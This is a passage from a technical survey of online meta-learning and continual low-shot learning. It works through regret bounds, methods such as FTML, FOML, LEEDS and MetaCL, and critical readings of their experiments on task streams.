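The theorem requires four conditions of every loss. Its gradient has length at most G. Its curvature is at most H, which makes it smooth, and at least h > 0, which makes it strongly convex. Its curvature also changes at a rate of at most ρ. Linear regression with squared error meets these conditions if the weights stay in a bounded region. If the step size is also small enough,

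α ≤ the smaller of 1/(2H) and h/(8ρG),

then the regret of FTML is at most of order (32G²/h) log T.

The proof reduces the problem to the classical one. Write g(w) = f(U(w)) for the loss after adaptation. Playing FTML on the losses f is the same as playing follow the leader on the losses g, and follow the leader has regret of order (4G²/h′) log T when every loss has curvature of at least h′. So it is enough to show that a gradient step doesn't destroy the curvature. With a single weight, differentiating g twice gives

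g″(w) = (1 − αf̂″(w))² f″(w′) − α f̂‴(w) f′(w′), where w′ = U(w).

Because α is at most 1/(2H), the bracket is at least ½ and the first term is at least h/4. The second term is at most αρG, which is at most h/8 by the other limit on α. The curvature of g is therefore at least h/8, and substituting h/8 for h′ gives the constant 32. Finn and colleagues prove the result for any number of weights.

The estimation example in the previous section is a special case. One gradient step on ½(w − x)² from the starting point μ gives μ + α(x − μ), which is the same shift towards the observation with b = α. Because the third derivative is zero, the theorem allows any step size up to ½, including the 0.091 used there.

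### What the bound leaves open

Regret compares the learner with the best single fixed starting point, and on some streams every fixed starting point is bad. In the estimation example, suppose the tasks have mean 0 in the first half of the stream and mean 4 in the second half. The best fixed starting point is 2, and with b = 0.091 its expected squared error is 3.4. A learner with zero regret would have the same error, while a learner that ignores all earlier tasks would have an error of only 1.

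Regret is also summed over the whole stream, so a learner can do badly on early tasks and still satisfy the bound, whose large constant allows many such tasks. Under the theorem's conditions, the loss on a task is never more than G²/(2h) above its lowest possible value, so any learner has regret of at most TG²/(2h). FTML's stated bound of 32(G²/h) ln T is smaller than this only when T exceeds 64 ln T, which takes about 380 tasks. Finn and colleagues tested the method only on shorter streams.

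The theorem assumes that FTML can minimise the expected losses of past tasks, but 25 labelled images give only a rough estimate of an expected loss. The score also counts each task only in its own round, so forgetting it later does not worsen the score. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

### Tests on three streams

For deep networks, Finn and colleagues approximate the rule by storing every task in a buffer. While data for the current task arrive, the learner repeatedly draws a task from the buffer, adapts to one batch of its data and uses the gradient on another batch to improve the starting weights. They compared this method with training from scratch on each task, training one model on all data so far, and training on the pooled data from earlier tasks before fine-tuning on the current one.

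The first stream, Rainbow MNIST, shows handwritten digits in seven background colours, two sizes and four rotations. Each of the 56 combinations is a task with 900 images. FTML needed fewer images to reach 90% accuracy as tasks accumulated, and it learned faster than all the alternatives.

The second stream has 90 tasks with 1,000 data points each. In each task, the network predicts the position and orientation of an object on a table, with a different object or camera angle. FTML learned many of these tasks from only 10 data points. Fine-tuning after pooled training did no better than pooled training alone, and sometimes did worse. Finn and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can overfit when a model has not been trained for it.

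The third stream consists of 5-way tasks from CIFAR-100. FTML did much better than training from scratch after 50 and 250 images, but training from scratch did about as well by 2,000 images. Similarly, prior knowledge makes little difference in the estimation example once a task has 50 observations. A variant of FTML that adapted only the last layer could not reach good accuracy on all tasks, which suggests that other methods with fixed features may have the same problem.

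FTML starts with no meta-training set but accumulates one. Its buffer held 50,400 labelled images by the end of Rainbow MNIST, and the object stream supplied 90,000, whereas the training classes of miniImageNet contain 38,400. The individual tasks were not small either, since 2,000 images in a 5-way task are 400 per class, and the stream in which FTML learned tasks from 10 data points supplied 1,000 for each task. The method also requires the start of each task to be identified. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that storing all the data sidesteps catastrophic forgetting, and leave the effect of limited memory to later work.

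These experiments therefore support the claim that a stream can replace a meta-training set if its tasks are large and the learner keeps all their data. This claim is narrower than continual low-shot learning requires, and later papers try to relax the conditions one or two at a time.

### Losses that are not convex

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Non-Convex Online Meta-Learning*, drop the assumption that losses are convex. They first explain that no efficient learner can then guarantee that ordinary regret grows slowly on every sequence of losses, unless P = NP. If such a learner received the same non-convex loss in every round, its average loss would approach the global minimum, which is NP-hard to find in general.

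They use *local regret* instead. In each round, they average the after-adaptation losses of the last m tasks, take the gradient of this average at the current weights, and square its length. Local regret is the sum of these squares over all rounds. If it grows slowly, the weights usually lie close to a point where no small change would improve the average. That point may be a poor local minimum, so the guarantee is much weaker than a bound on the loss itself.

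The bound assumes bounded, smooth losses. It grows with the square of log T, but only if the window m grows in proportion to T. A long window brings back two of the original difficulties. The learner again looks for one starting point that suits a large part of the stream, and it needs the data from all the tasks in the window to compute the gradient at its current weights.

Their experiment is closer to low-shot learning than those of Finn and colleagues. Each round is a 5-way 5-shot task from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The learner adapts to 25 images, is tested on 75 more, and may then learn from the test images too. The learner improved as tasks accumulated and did better than training from scratch. A single model trained on all the data did little better than guessing, probably because the same output stands for a different character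 in each task.

In *Achieving Better Local Regret Bound for Online Non-Convex Bilevel Optimization*, Jia, Wang and Chen (2026) bound local regret without a window when the outer problem may be non-convex but each inner problem is strongly convex. A meta-learner fits this setting if the outer problem is to find shared features and the inner problem is to fit a regularised last layer for each task. The bound is of order 1 + V, where V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in the outer loss at any point from one round to the next. They also prove that no algorithm of the same general type can do better.

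This result is discouraging for few-shot tasks. If consecutive tasks are unrelated draws from a fixed distribution, the loss changes by a similar amount from each task to the next, so V grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees any progress. Averaging over a window removes V from the bound, but the guarantee then applies to groups of tasks rather than individual ones.

### Boundaries that nobody announces

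FTML returns to its starting weights at every task boundary, so it has to know where the boundaries are. Rajasegaran, Finn and Levine (2022), in *Fully Online Meta-Learning Without Task Boundaries*, remove both the boundaries and the resets. Their method, FOML, keeps two sets of weights for the same network. The online weights φ make the predictions and never reset. After every ten data points, they change by

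φ ← φ − α∇(loss on the new data) + 2αβ(θ − φ),

where θ is the second set, the meta-weights, and β sets how strongly θ pulls on φ. The method then draws old data points at random from a buffer, measures the loss of φ on them, and differentiates through the last few online updates to find a θ that would have made this loss smaller.

FOML still stores all the data. It also assumes that tasks are not mutually exclusive, meaning that one function could in principle solve them all. A model adapted to the current task can do well on random old data points, which come from many tasks, only if the tasks don't contradict each other. Ordinary 5-way tasks break this assumption, as the sine curves do, because "class 1" means something different in each task.

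The experiments satisfy this assumption. On Rainbow MNIST, where each digit keeps the same label in every task, FOML reached an error of about 10% in fewer than 20 tasks. FTML was much slower, even though it was given the task boundaries. For CIFAR-100, Rajasegaran and colleagues changed the question to whether two images show the same class, which has a consistent answer across tasks. Each task has five classes, three of them new since the previous task, and the stream has 1,200 tasks. The error fell from 50% to about 15%. But CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes, so an average class enters the stream about 36 times, and later tasks mostly contain classes the network has already been trained on. Low error late in the stream is therefore weak evidence that FOML learns unfamiliar classes faster.

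Another solution is to detect the boundaries between tasks. *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces LEEDS, which measures the current task model's loss on each new labelled batch. If the loss exceeds a threshold, LEEDS treats the batch as the start of a new task and adapts from the meta-model again. Otherwise it keeps training the current model. A second test checks whether the inputs appear to differ from the earlier training data. If they do, the meta-model keeps learning from the task until it ends. LEEDS needs only the current batch, so its memory use doesn't grow with the stream.

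In exchange, LEEDS requires a meta-training set again. Like Continual-MAML, an earlier method for changing streams, it starts from a model that MAML has trained on a separate collection of tasks. Sow and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy a system in a complex environment without first giving it any basic knowledge. That is reasonable for many applications, but because LEEDS starts with such knowledge, their results provide little evidence about learning from scratch.

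Their comparison also shows how much FOML depends on its assumptions. The streams mixed tasks from Omniglot, the pre-training dataset, with tasks from two new datasets. When each new batch had a 90% chance of continuing the current task, LEEDS averaged 96.4% on handwritten digits and 82.9% on pictures of clothing, compared with 70.8% and 64.8% for FOML. Sow and colleagues attribute FOML's low scores to mutually exclusive tasks. On a larger stream of photographs, FOML ran out of memory after about 6,500 rounds.

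Some applications do have known task boundaries. *CoMetaPNS* (2026) meta-learns models of the electrical activity of individual hearts from a stream that switches between patients. The method has access to the time of each switch but not the new patient's identity, so it counts every switch as a new task. A returning patient is therefore counted as several tasks, and the method's stored sample represents the patients less accurately as switches accumulate.

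### Comparators that change

Theorists call regret against one fixed choice *static* regret. *Dynamic* regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change over time, which would expose the failure in the example with means 0 and 4. But if the sequence can change freely, no learner can keep up with it in general, so useful bounds require a limit on how fast it changes.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019) uses this approach for learned starting points. When losses are convex, gradient descent that starts at distance D from a task's best weights has regret of at most about DG√m after m examples. Halving D halves the bound. The outer loop can therefore treat the squared distance as its loss and track a starting point that moves with the tasks. This needs much less computation and memory than FTML, because the outer loop uses only an estimate of each task's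 best weights and can discard the data.

Sow and colleagues also let the comparator differ from task to task. Their bound on the average regret per task is of order

(σ² + (log T)/T) / (1 − c²) + a term for detection errors,

where σ² is the variance of the tasks' best weights around their overall mean, and c < 1 measures how quickly adaptation converges. More similar tasks make σ² smaller but are harder to tell apart, so the detection term may rise. Although every task has its own comparator, σ² measures distances from a single centre for the whole stream. In the example with means 0 and 4, it would be 4.1, compared with 0.1 within each half. The proof also covers a different update from the one in the experiments, because it assumes that the learner finds out each task's best weights afterwards.

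All these results concern a starting point. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) points out that they require the best weights for different tasks to be close together, although tasks can share features even when their best weights are far apart. For example, two classifiers might use the same features with opposite signs. The best starting point between them is zero, which contains no information about the features.

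*Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) gives a guarantee for features learned in sequence. It studies linear bandits, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. Rewards depend on d features, and all tasks use the same k combinations of them. Unlike earlier work, the paper does not assume that the tasks are diverse enough to reveal every combination between them. The result improves on learning each task separately only when tasks last much longer than d² rounds, and one term of the bound amounts to sacrificing about kd tasks to learn the features. With d = 100 and k = 5, each task must last much longer than 10,000 rounds, and about 500 tasks are sacrificed. *Meta-LinEXP3* (2026) allows an adversary to choose the rewards, and the regret from learning across tasks still grows more slowly than the number of tasks. However, the total regret can grow in proportion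 to that number if the tasks are unrelated.

### How much of the past to use

FTML gives every earlier task equal weight. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, ask when this is a mistake. They compare a joint learner, which trains on all data so far, with an independent learner, which resets at each task boundary and trains only on the current task. Both make the same number of updates and are scored on their average error on the current task, including errors made while learning it.

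For a task of N training steps, the advantage of the joint learner is

(Δ_independent − Δ_joint)/N − I.

Here Δ is the total extra error that a learner accumulates before it converges, and I is the difference between the two learners' errors once both have converged. Starting again adds a roughly fixed amount to the independent learner's total error, which matters less as tasks get longer, while I does not shrink. If joint training leads to a worse final solution, I is positive and the two learners break even at a task length of N = (Δ_independent − Δ_joint)/I. For example, if the difference in Δ is 240 and I is 0.04, the joint learner loses its advantage after 6,000 steps.

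The experimental results are consistent with the formula. CLEAR consists of photographs of ten classes taken between 2004 and 2014, and its tasks change slowly. With 3,000 steps per task, the joint learner averaged 68.1% accuracy and the independent learner 46.5%. With 12,000 steps, they averaged 73.2% and 64.1%, a smaller gap. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the independent learner was more accurate, at 47.0% against 43.0%. It also succeeded more often on a series of ten robot-arm tasks.

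Lanzillota and colleagues then analyse a learner that trains only on the last W tasks. The best W depends on how the tasks' solutions move over time. If the solutions stay in a bounded region, the learner should use all earlier tasks. If they drift steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they follow a random walk, the best window has a finite length that depends on how long each task lasts. In one simulation, the best window was 173 tasks when each task had a single training step, 17 for ten steps, two for 100 and one for 1,000.

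Very short tasks therefore favour a long memory, which suggests that low-shot streams benefit most from earlier data. The analysis does not quite cover these streams, however, because it assumes that task switches are known, that each training step draws fresh data, and that learning converges within the task. A network that converges on 25 images has mostly memorised them, and its final error on new images may well be higher than the joint learner's. In that case I is negative, and there is no task length beyond which earlier tasks hurt performance. Choosing W also requires knowing what kind of drift to expect.

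Lanzillota and colleagues argue that every continual learning method makes some prediction about future tasks, and that designers should make this prediction explicit. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained networks with standard continual learning methods on sequences of up to 20 tasks. After each task, they let the network adapt to ten examples of future tasks. If a method improves the ability to learn, accuracy on these future tasks should rise along the sequence. In the longer sequences, it rose only slightly for replay methods and plain gradient descent, and it fell for elastic weight consolidation, a penalty method.

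They then added a round of MAML before each task, using a few examples from each of the next one to three tasks. With many of the methods, this improved 5-shot accuracy on tasks beyond these. On a real stream, a learner could do this only by staying up to three tasks behind the data. The learner would also need large tasks, because after each MAML round the network trained on the full data of the next task.

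## Experiments on streams that begin with no earlier tasks

MetaCL, which Le and colleagues designed for continual low-shot learning, trains one network on one small task after another. It keeps a copy of the weights from before the current task and an importance value for every weight. It does not store old examples, start from a meta-trained model or look ahead in the stream, whereas most of the methods in the previous section do at least one of these.

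### How MetaCL trains on a task

A task with ten classes and 20 examples of each has 200 images, which MetaCL processes in two batches of 100. It splits each batch at random into ten pieces of ten images. Starting from the current weights w, it takes an ordinary gradient step on each piece in turn:

w₁ = w − α∇ℓ₁(w), w₂ = w₁ − α∇ℓ₂(w₁), and so on up to w₁₀,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on piece i. These ten steps only serve to find a direction. MetaCL then goes back to w and computes

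g₁ = (w − w₁₀) / 10α,

which is the average of the ten gradients along the way. It adds a correction that protects earlier tasks, takes one real step from w and moves on to the next batch.

If all ten gradients came from the starting point w, g₁ would be the ordinary gradient of the batch. But the earlier pieces have already moved the weights by the time a later piece has its turn. For small α, a Taylor expansion gives the gradient on the second piece as

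∇ℓ₂(w₁) ≈ ∇ℓ₂(w) − α∇²ℓ₂(w)∇ℓ₁(w).

Because the order is random, the two pieces are equally likely to come the other way round, which swaps the indices in the last term. By the product rule, the average of that term over both orders is

−(α/2) [∇²ℓ₂(w)∇ℓ₁(w) + ∇²ℓ₁(w)∇ℓ₂(w)] = −(α/2) ∇[∇ℓ₁(w)·∇ℓ₂(w)].

A step against g₁ therefore lowers the loss on both pieces and increases the dot product of their gradients. When that product is large, a change that lowers the loss on one piece also lowers it on the other. Learning features that most photographs of a class share should have this effect, unlike learning the background of a single photograph. This is why Le and colleagues expect MetaCL to learn more from a few images than ordinary training does. The argument holds only if α and the number of pieces are small.

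The update comes from Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018. Reptile takes several gradient steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with many other tasks. MetaCL applies the same formula to pieces of a single batch, all with the same classes. It never trains on an unfamiliar task and then evaluates how well it learned, so it has no outer loop in the sense of the earlier sections. If MetaCL makes later tasks easier, it does so by learning better features for the current one.

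### Protecting old tasks by projection

To limit forgetting, MetaCL uses the penalty from the first section, Σₖ Ωₖ (wₖ − vₖ)², which charges for changes to weights that mattered before. One version adds the gradient of this penalty, g₂, with a fixed multiplier β. The other version asks whether the step would increase the penalty at all. If g₁·g₂ is zero or positive, it would not, and MetaCL leaves g₁ unchanged. If the product is negative, MetaCL removes the part of g₁ that conflicts with the penalty:

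g = g₁ − [(g₁·g₂) / (g₂·g₂)] g₂.

For example, if g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the result is g = (2, 2), which is at right angles to g₂. Of all the directions that leave the penalty unchanged to first order, g is the closest to g₁. Gradient episodic memory makes a similar correction but uses stored examples instead of the penalty.

Multiplying the penalty by any constant doesn't change g, so the projection removes the long search for a good β. Some tuning is still needed, because Le and colleagues found that adding a small constant to the multiplier of g₂ protected old tasks better. The projection helped most where a fixed β worked badly. In one stream with 50 examples per class, it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.8%.

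### What MetaCL achieved

Le and colleagues ran experiments on three streams. One divides CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. Another divides CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, into ten tasks of 20 species. The third, Permuted MNIST, has 20 tasks that all use the same ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed order. On CIFAR-100 and CUB, the network receives a label identifying the task each test image belongs to, so it classifies the image into one of 10 or 20 classes rather than 100 or 200.

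The experiments added MetaCL to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), path integral (PI) and memory aware synapses (MAS), three penalty methods that differ in how they compute the importance values. On CIFAR-100 with 20 examples per class, plain fine-tuning on the ten tasks in sequence ended with an average accuracy of 22.9% across all of them. The PI penalty raised this to 34.8%, and adding MetaCL raised it to 39.8%. MetaCL without any penalty reached only 27.5%, so protection against forgetting contributed more than the new update. On CUB with ten examples per species, adding MetaCL raised accuracy from 32.7% to 45.7% with the EWC penalty and from 38.1% to 48.7% with PI. Each figure is an average over three runs.

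The advantage on CIFAR-100 shrinks as the tasks get larger. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the last column for a network trained on all tasks together.

| Examples per class | Fine-tuning | PI penalty | PI penalty with MetaCL | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| 200 | 38.7 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 60.4 |
| 500 | 40.8 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

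The gain falls from 5.0 points to 1.0, as one would expect if MetaCL makes up for missing data. On Permuted MNIST, however, the gain over PI rises from 5.4 points with 20 examples per class to 12.3 with 50, then falls to 5.5 with 500.

Le and colleagues call a network trained on all tasks together an "oracle". On CIFAR-100, this network does worse with 500 examples per class than with 200, and MetaCL outperforms it from 50 upward. The network probably needed more training or better settings, so matching it is weak evidence that MetaCL loses little by seeing tasks in sequence. On Permuted MNIST, joint training stayed between 10 and 18 points ahead of the best MetaCL variant.

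### Whether the stream supplied the prior knowledge

Le and colleagues also measured *forward adaptation*, which is the accuracy on a task immediately after learning it, minus the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone. This roughly measures how much earlier tasks help with later ones. On CIFAR-100 with 20 examples per class, fine-tuning had a forward adaptation of +4.1 points, so the earlier small tasks did help. This is the cleanest estimate in the paper because fine-tuning uses the ordinary update with no protection against forgetting.

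The PI penalty turned this benefit into a loss of 0.5 points, because the weights it holds in place can't adapt to the new task. With MetaCL, forward adaptation rose to +4.5. This 5.0-point improvement is as large as the whole gain in final accuracy, so MetaCL helped by learning each new task better and had little effect on forgetting. However, some of the improvement may be unrelated to earlier tasks, because the same update might also help a network that sees only one task. The comparison is fair only if the single-task network used that update too.

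On CUB, the bird dataset, by contrast, every method had negative forward adaptation, from −17.4 points for EWC to −0.3 for MAS with MetaCL. Le and colleagues started from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, that had already trained on ImageNet. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, dozens of them birds. The paper describes the single-task network as randomly initialised, but the reported scores put its accuracy at around 55%. That is implausibly high for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 200 photographs of 20 species, so it presumably started from the ImageNet weights too. If so, the earlier bird tasks did not make later ones easier, and MetaCL helped only by preserving more of what the network had learned from ImageNet.

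Two of the three experiments therefore meet the condition of "no extra dataset", and both use at least 20 examples per class. Le and colleagues considered one and five examples per class, the usual sizes in meta-learning, but left them for future work because they knew of no algorithm that could learn from scratch with so few examples without overfitting. They define low-shot learning as learning from a few examples to a few dozen, so their from-scratch results cover the upper part of that range but not the lower end, where meta-learning methods do well.

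*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) also identifies, as a separate problem from forgetting, that training on tasks one by one misses chances to use earlier tasks to help with the current one. It defines a "low-budget" stream, in which every task has few labelled examples. This definition is looser than Le and colleagues' because the learner may keep a limited amount of experience from earlier tasks.

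### Few-shot tests along a sequence

The few-shot tests by Inamdar and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, show more directly whether a stream can replace a meta-training set. The training tasks, however, were large. In the two sequences that divide CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, each task has five classes and 2,500 training images, and the network went through them 50 times.

One of the two CIFAR-100 sequences groups classes at random, and the other groups them by the dataset's own categories, so that one task might consist of five kinds of fish. Random grouping makes the tasks more alike, because learning to recognize sharks in one task can help the network recognize trout in another. A third 20-task sequence uses the ten MNIST digits, rotated by another 20 degrees in each task. Two shorter sequences have five and ten tasks.

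Inamdar and colleagues compared six methods, all starting from random weights. One is plain gradient descent, which does nothing to prevent forgetting. Two methods replay stored examples, and one of these also stores the network's old outputs. The others are EWC, A-GEM (a more efficient form of gradient episodic memory) and MER, which combines replay with Reptile updates.

After every task, they saved the network and tested copies of it on all tasks in the sequence, past and future. Before each test, they trained the copy for ten gradient steps on k examples of the task being tested, with k set to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. A sequence of 20 tasks therefore required 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests of each method.

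### Old tasks recover after five examples

Without any examples, plain gradient descent often did little better than guessing on old tasks, the usual sign of catastrophic forgetting. After five examples, its accuracy came close to that of the replay methods, and in every sequence it nearly returned to its earlier best. Sometimes one or two examples per class greatly improved its accuracy.

Inamdar and colleagues found that five examples raised accuracy much more on old tasks than on future ones, which the network had not yet trained on. If the network were learning the old tasks from scratch, the examples would have helped equally with both. Much of the old knowledge must therefore have survived in the weights, even though the network no longer used it. Inamdar and colleagues compare this to the relearning effect in psychology, in which people quickly recover material they seem to have forgotten.

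They suggest that practitioners could sometimes skip replay during training and instead show the network a few examples when an old task returns. This saves computation, but someone has to know which task has returned and supply labelled examples of it. If those examples come from storage, the learner still needs a memory of every task. The strict setting of Le and colleagues allows neither option, because it forbids old examples and tests the network on old tasks without a reminder. The network had also learned each old task from thousands of images. Five examples can only restore what it had already learned, so a network that had seen just 25 images of a task would have less to recover.

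### Per-shot plasticity

Researchers usually measure plasticity as accuracy on the current task right after training on it. By this measure, all six methods performed similarly, since 2,500 images are enough for any of them to learn a task. The methods differed when Inamdar and colleagues gave them ten examples of a future task. EWC did well in the short MNIST sequence and badly in long ones, while plain gradient descent remained competitive throughout.

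Accuracy after ten examples depends on both where a network starts and how fast it improves. To isolate the speed, Inamdar and colleagues introduced *per-shot plasticity*. Let eₖ be the error after k examples. The area under the error curve, computed with trapezoids between neighbouring values k and k′, is

A = Σ (k′ − k)(eₖ + eₖ′)/2.

Dividing A by K, the largest number of examples, gives the average error during adaptation. The measure then rescales this average so that the worst error on the curve counts as 1 and the best as 0:

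S = (A/K − lowest error) / (highest error − lowest error).

A lower S means faster adaptation. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the lowest error before dividing by K. That version can exceed 1, although the text describes a score between 0 and 1, so the formula above follows the description.)

Three invented learners show how the score behaves.

| Learner | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | S |
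|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves early | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Improves late | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hardly improves | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The score correctly ranks the first learner above the second, although the two have the same starting and final errors. But it rates the third learner best, which learned almost nothing and reached its final error immediately. The forgetting score has a similar flaw.

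This happens in the real results too. On the CIFAR-100 sequence with random groups, EWC and plain gradient descent had the best per-shot plasticity for future tasks, although EWC's accuracy on those tasks fell as the sequence went on. Replay methods were more accurate after a few examples but had worse plasticity scores. Inamdar and colleagues also used different step sizes for the ten test steps, which makes the methods harder to compare. On this sequence, the step size was 0.2 for EWC and plain gradient descent, 0.1 and 0.03 for the two experience-replay methods, and 0.03 for A-GEM. Larger steps may account for some of the apparent speed of EWC and plain gradient descent.

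Comparing a method with itself at different points in the sequence avoids that problem, and it is also the comparison that matters for learning to learn. In general, a network learned its last tasks about as quickly as its early ones, although A-GEM improved along the sequence that grouped related classes together. On the rotated digits, accuracy on future tasks rose near the end. But the digits are upright again after 18 turns of 20 degrees, so the last two tasks repeat the first two, apart from small random rotations.

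A full sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks contains 50,000 training images, more than the 38,400 in the training classes of miniImageNet, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Missing out on the practice at adapting that meta-training provides can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary pre-training on many classes at once can also prepare a network for few-shot tasks. In these sequences, the network had neither practice at adapting nor access to many classes at once.

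### Foresight and its cost

The MAML updates on upcoming tasks, which Inamdar and colleagues call *foresight* meta-learning, supply the missing practice. Suppose the network has finished task t and has weights w. For each of the next three tasks i, a copy adapts to a few training examples, giving weights Uᵢ(w), and other examples of the same task measure its loss Lᵢ. The network then moves to

w′ = w − η∇ [Lₜ₊₁(Uₜ₊₁(w)) + Lₜ₊₂(Uₜ₊₂(w)) + Lₜ₊₃(Uₜ₊₃(w))],

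and trains on the full data of task t + 1 in the usual way, starting from w′. Five examples per class make 25 images for each five-class task. Follow the meta-leader solves almost the same problem with tasks from the past.

Accuracy rose on tasks beyond the look-ahead and, on some sequences, on old tasks too. On the rotated digits, fine-tuning on the same future examples generally helped less than MAML, which suggests that practice at adapting matters, not just the extra images. Letting the copy learn the three future tasks one after another, instead of separately, made little difference.

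The method failed in several cases. When the CIFAR-100 tasks followed the dataset's categories, five-shot accuracy on future tasks got worse, probably because learning to classify fish does little to prepare a network to classify furniture. EWC gained little. On the rotated digits, accuracy improved but per-shot plasticity stayed flat, so the networks did not become quicker to learn the tasks.

On the category-based sequence, plasticity improved but accuracy fell. Of the three sequences with 20 tasks, only the one with random groups shows improvement on both measures. Its later tasks are also the most likely to contain relatives of classes the network has already learned. The evidence for learning to learn, as opposed to learning about animals that keep reappearing, therefore comes from one favourable case.

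Inamdar and colleagues present foresight as a proof of concept, and it requires the learner to lag up to three tasks behind the stream. With large tasks, this delays learning, but the look-ahead needs only a small fraction of the data, 25 of 2,500 images. In a stream of 5-way 5-shot tasks, those 25 images would be the entire task, and the learner would in effect build a meta-training set of three tasks that moves along with the stream.

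### An implicit meta-learner for old tasks

According to *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026), a continual learner may also get some of the benefit of MAML without an explicit inner and outer loop. The paper's method combines the two main remedies for forgetting by replaying artificial examples of old tasks and adding the EWC penalty, which keeps the weights inside a "trust region" around earlier solutions.

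The argument concerns what happens near the weights v that solved an old task. There the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so its gradient at nearby weights w is about F(w − v), where the Fisher information F approximates the curvature. Replay and the penalty both push along this gradient, with strengths β and λ, and their sum is

(β + λ) F(w − v).

MAML, applied to the same old task with a single inner step of size α, has the gradient

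(I − αF) F(w − v).

Wang and colleagues use diffusion models, networks that generate images or movements by removing noise step by step. Nearly all of the measured curvature in these models lies along one direction. If the curvature along that direction is ρ, then F² = ρF, and the MAML gradient simplifies to (1 − αρ)F(w − v). This gradient points the same way as the combined update if αρ < 1.

They checked this in a robot-control network with 83 million weights. The old-task part of their update had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the exact MAML gradient (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), which is strong agreement for vectors with so many entries.

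But the derivation supports a weaker claim than the title suggests, because under the same approximations replay alone gives βF(w − v) and the penalty alone gives λF(w − v), which also point in MAML's direction. Near an old solution with one steep direction, almost anything that lowers the old loss resembles MAML. Consistent with this, the replay gradient alone had a similarity of 0.92 with the gradient after MAML's inner step, which is the version of MAML without second derivatives. Adding the penalty to replay keeps the weights where the approximations hold. Without the penalty, the network moved about 7.5 times as far from its first solution along the protected direction.

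On a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, the combined method ended with an average success rate of 88.3%, compared with 85.3% for replay alone and about 18% for the EWC penalty alone or for fine-tuning. After each switch to a new task, Wang and colleagues counted the training steps until success on the first task returned to 80% of its original level. The combined method needed at most 35 steps and replay alone at most 45, so most of this speed did not depend on the combination. The difference was larger with a stricter target of 90%. After the last task, the combined method reached that target in two steps, while replay alone took 8,000.

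The combined method also did best on a sequence of ten image-generation tasks with 50 ImageNet classes each. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 44.5, compared with 53.4 for replay. After every task switch, it recovered to within 30% of the original quality on the first task, whereas replay stopped doing so after the fourth task. Under a stricter 10% target, the combined method recovered only after the first two switches, no more often than plain fine-tuning.

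Follow the meta-leader did badly in the same comparison, with a score of 172.5 on the images and a 78.5% success rate on the robot tasks. To keep memory and computation comparable, Wang and colleagues ran it without second derivatives and with generated examples in place of its usual store of real ones. They suggest that errors in the generated images may have spoiled both its practice and its scoring. The result is weak evidence about the original method, which keeps all its data.

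Fast recovery here also differs from few-shot learning because the network keeps replaying the old task while it trains on the new one, so the steps that restore the old task include practice on it. The argument also covers only tasks that the network has already solved, because v has to exist. Wang and colleagues state that they are interested in old tasks, and they expect weaker benefits when tasks differ so much that no shared solution lies near the first. Inamdar and colleagues found that even unprotected networks recover old tasks from five examples, so quick recovery alone does not show that a network has learned how to learn. Neither result shows that a network starting from nothing becomes better at new tasks with few examples.

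### Evidence from factories

Researchers made all these streams by dividing up a dataset or a set of simulations. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) instead used industrial data in which the conditions changed naturally: maintenance data from Bosch that cover 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations enter production while older ones keep running, so the model must learn from the new data and still predict well for the old machines. As with the rotated digits, the model must answer the same question about changing inputs.

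Continual learning methods predicted better than fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and separate models for each configuration, and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines. The comparison with separate models is the most relevant here, because a shared model that learns configurations in sequence can do better than a model for each one only if experience with some configurations is useful for others. This is transfer along a real stream, which is longer than most of the benchmark sequences above.

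The 40% saving at Bosch supports continual learning where storage is the limit, but it is not evidence of how well continual learning works in low-shot settings, where labelled examples are the limit. Bosch's machines produce more sensor readings than the company can feasibly keep and retrain on. A new configuration may still have few recorded failures at first, since a machine can generate readings all day and rarely break down, but the number of failures cannot be inferred from the total volume of data.

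Some factories have little labelled data. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies welding data with only 270 observations, one for each welding cycle, split equally among nine classes. Three of the classes, all with damaged tools, arrive later. According to the paper, such data are proprietary, expensive to label and slow to accumulate at any one site. Scarcity also makes progress harder to measure. The test set has 36 observations from the six old classes, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, more than half of MetaCL's advantage over the PI penalty on CIFAR-100.

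## Experiments that send a meta-trained model into a changing stream

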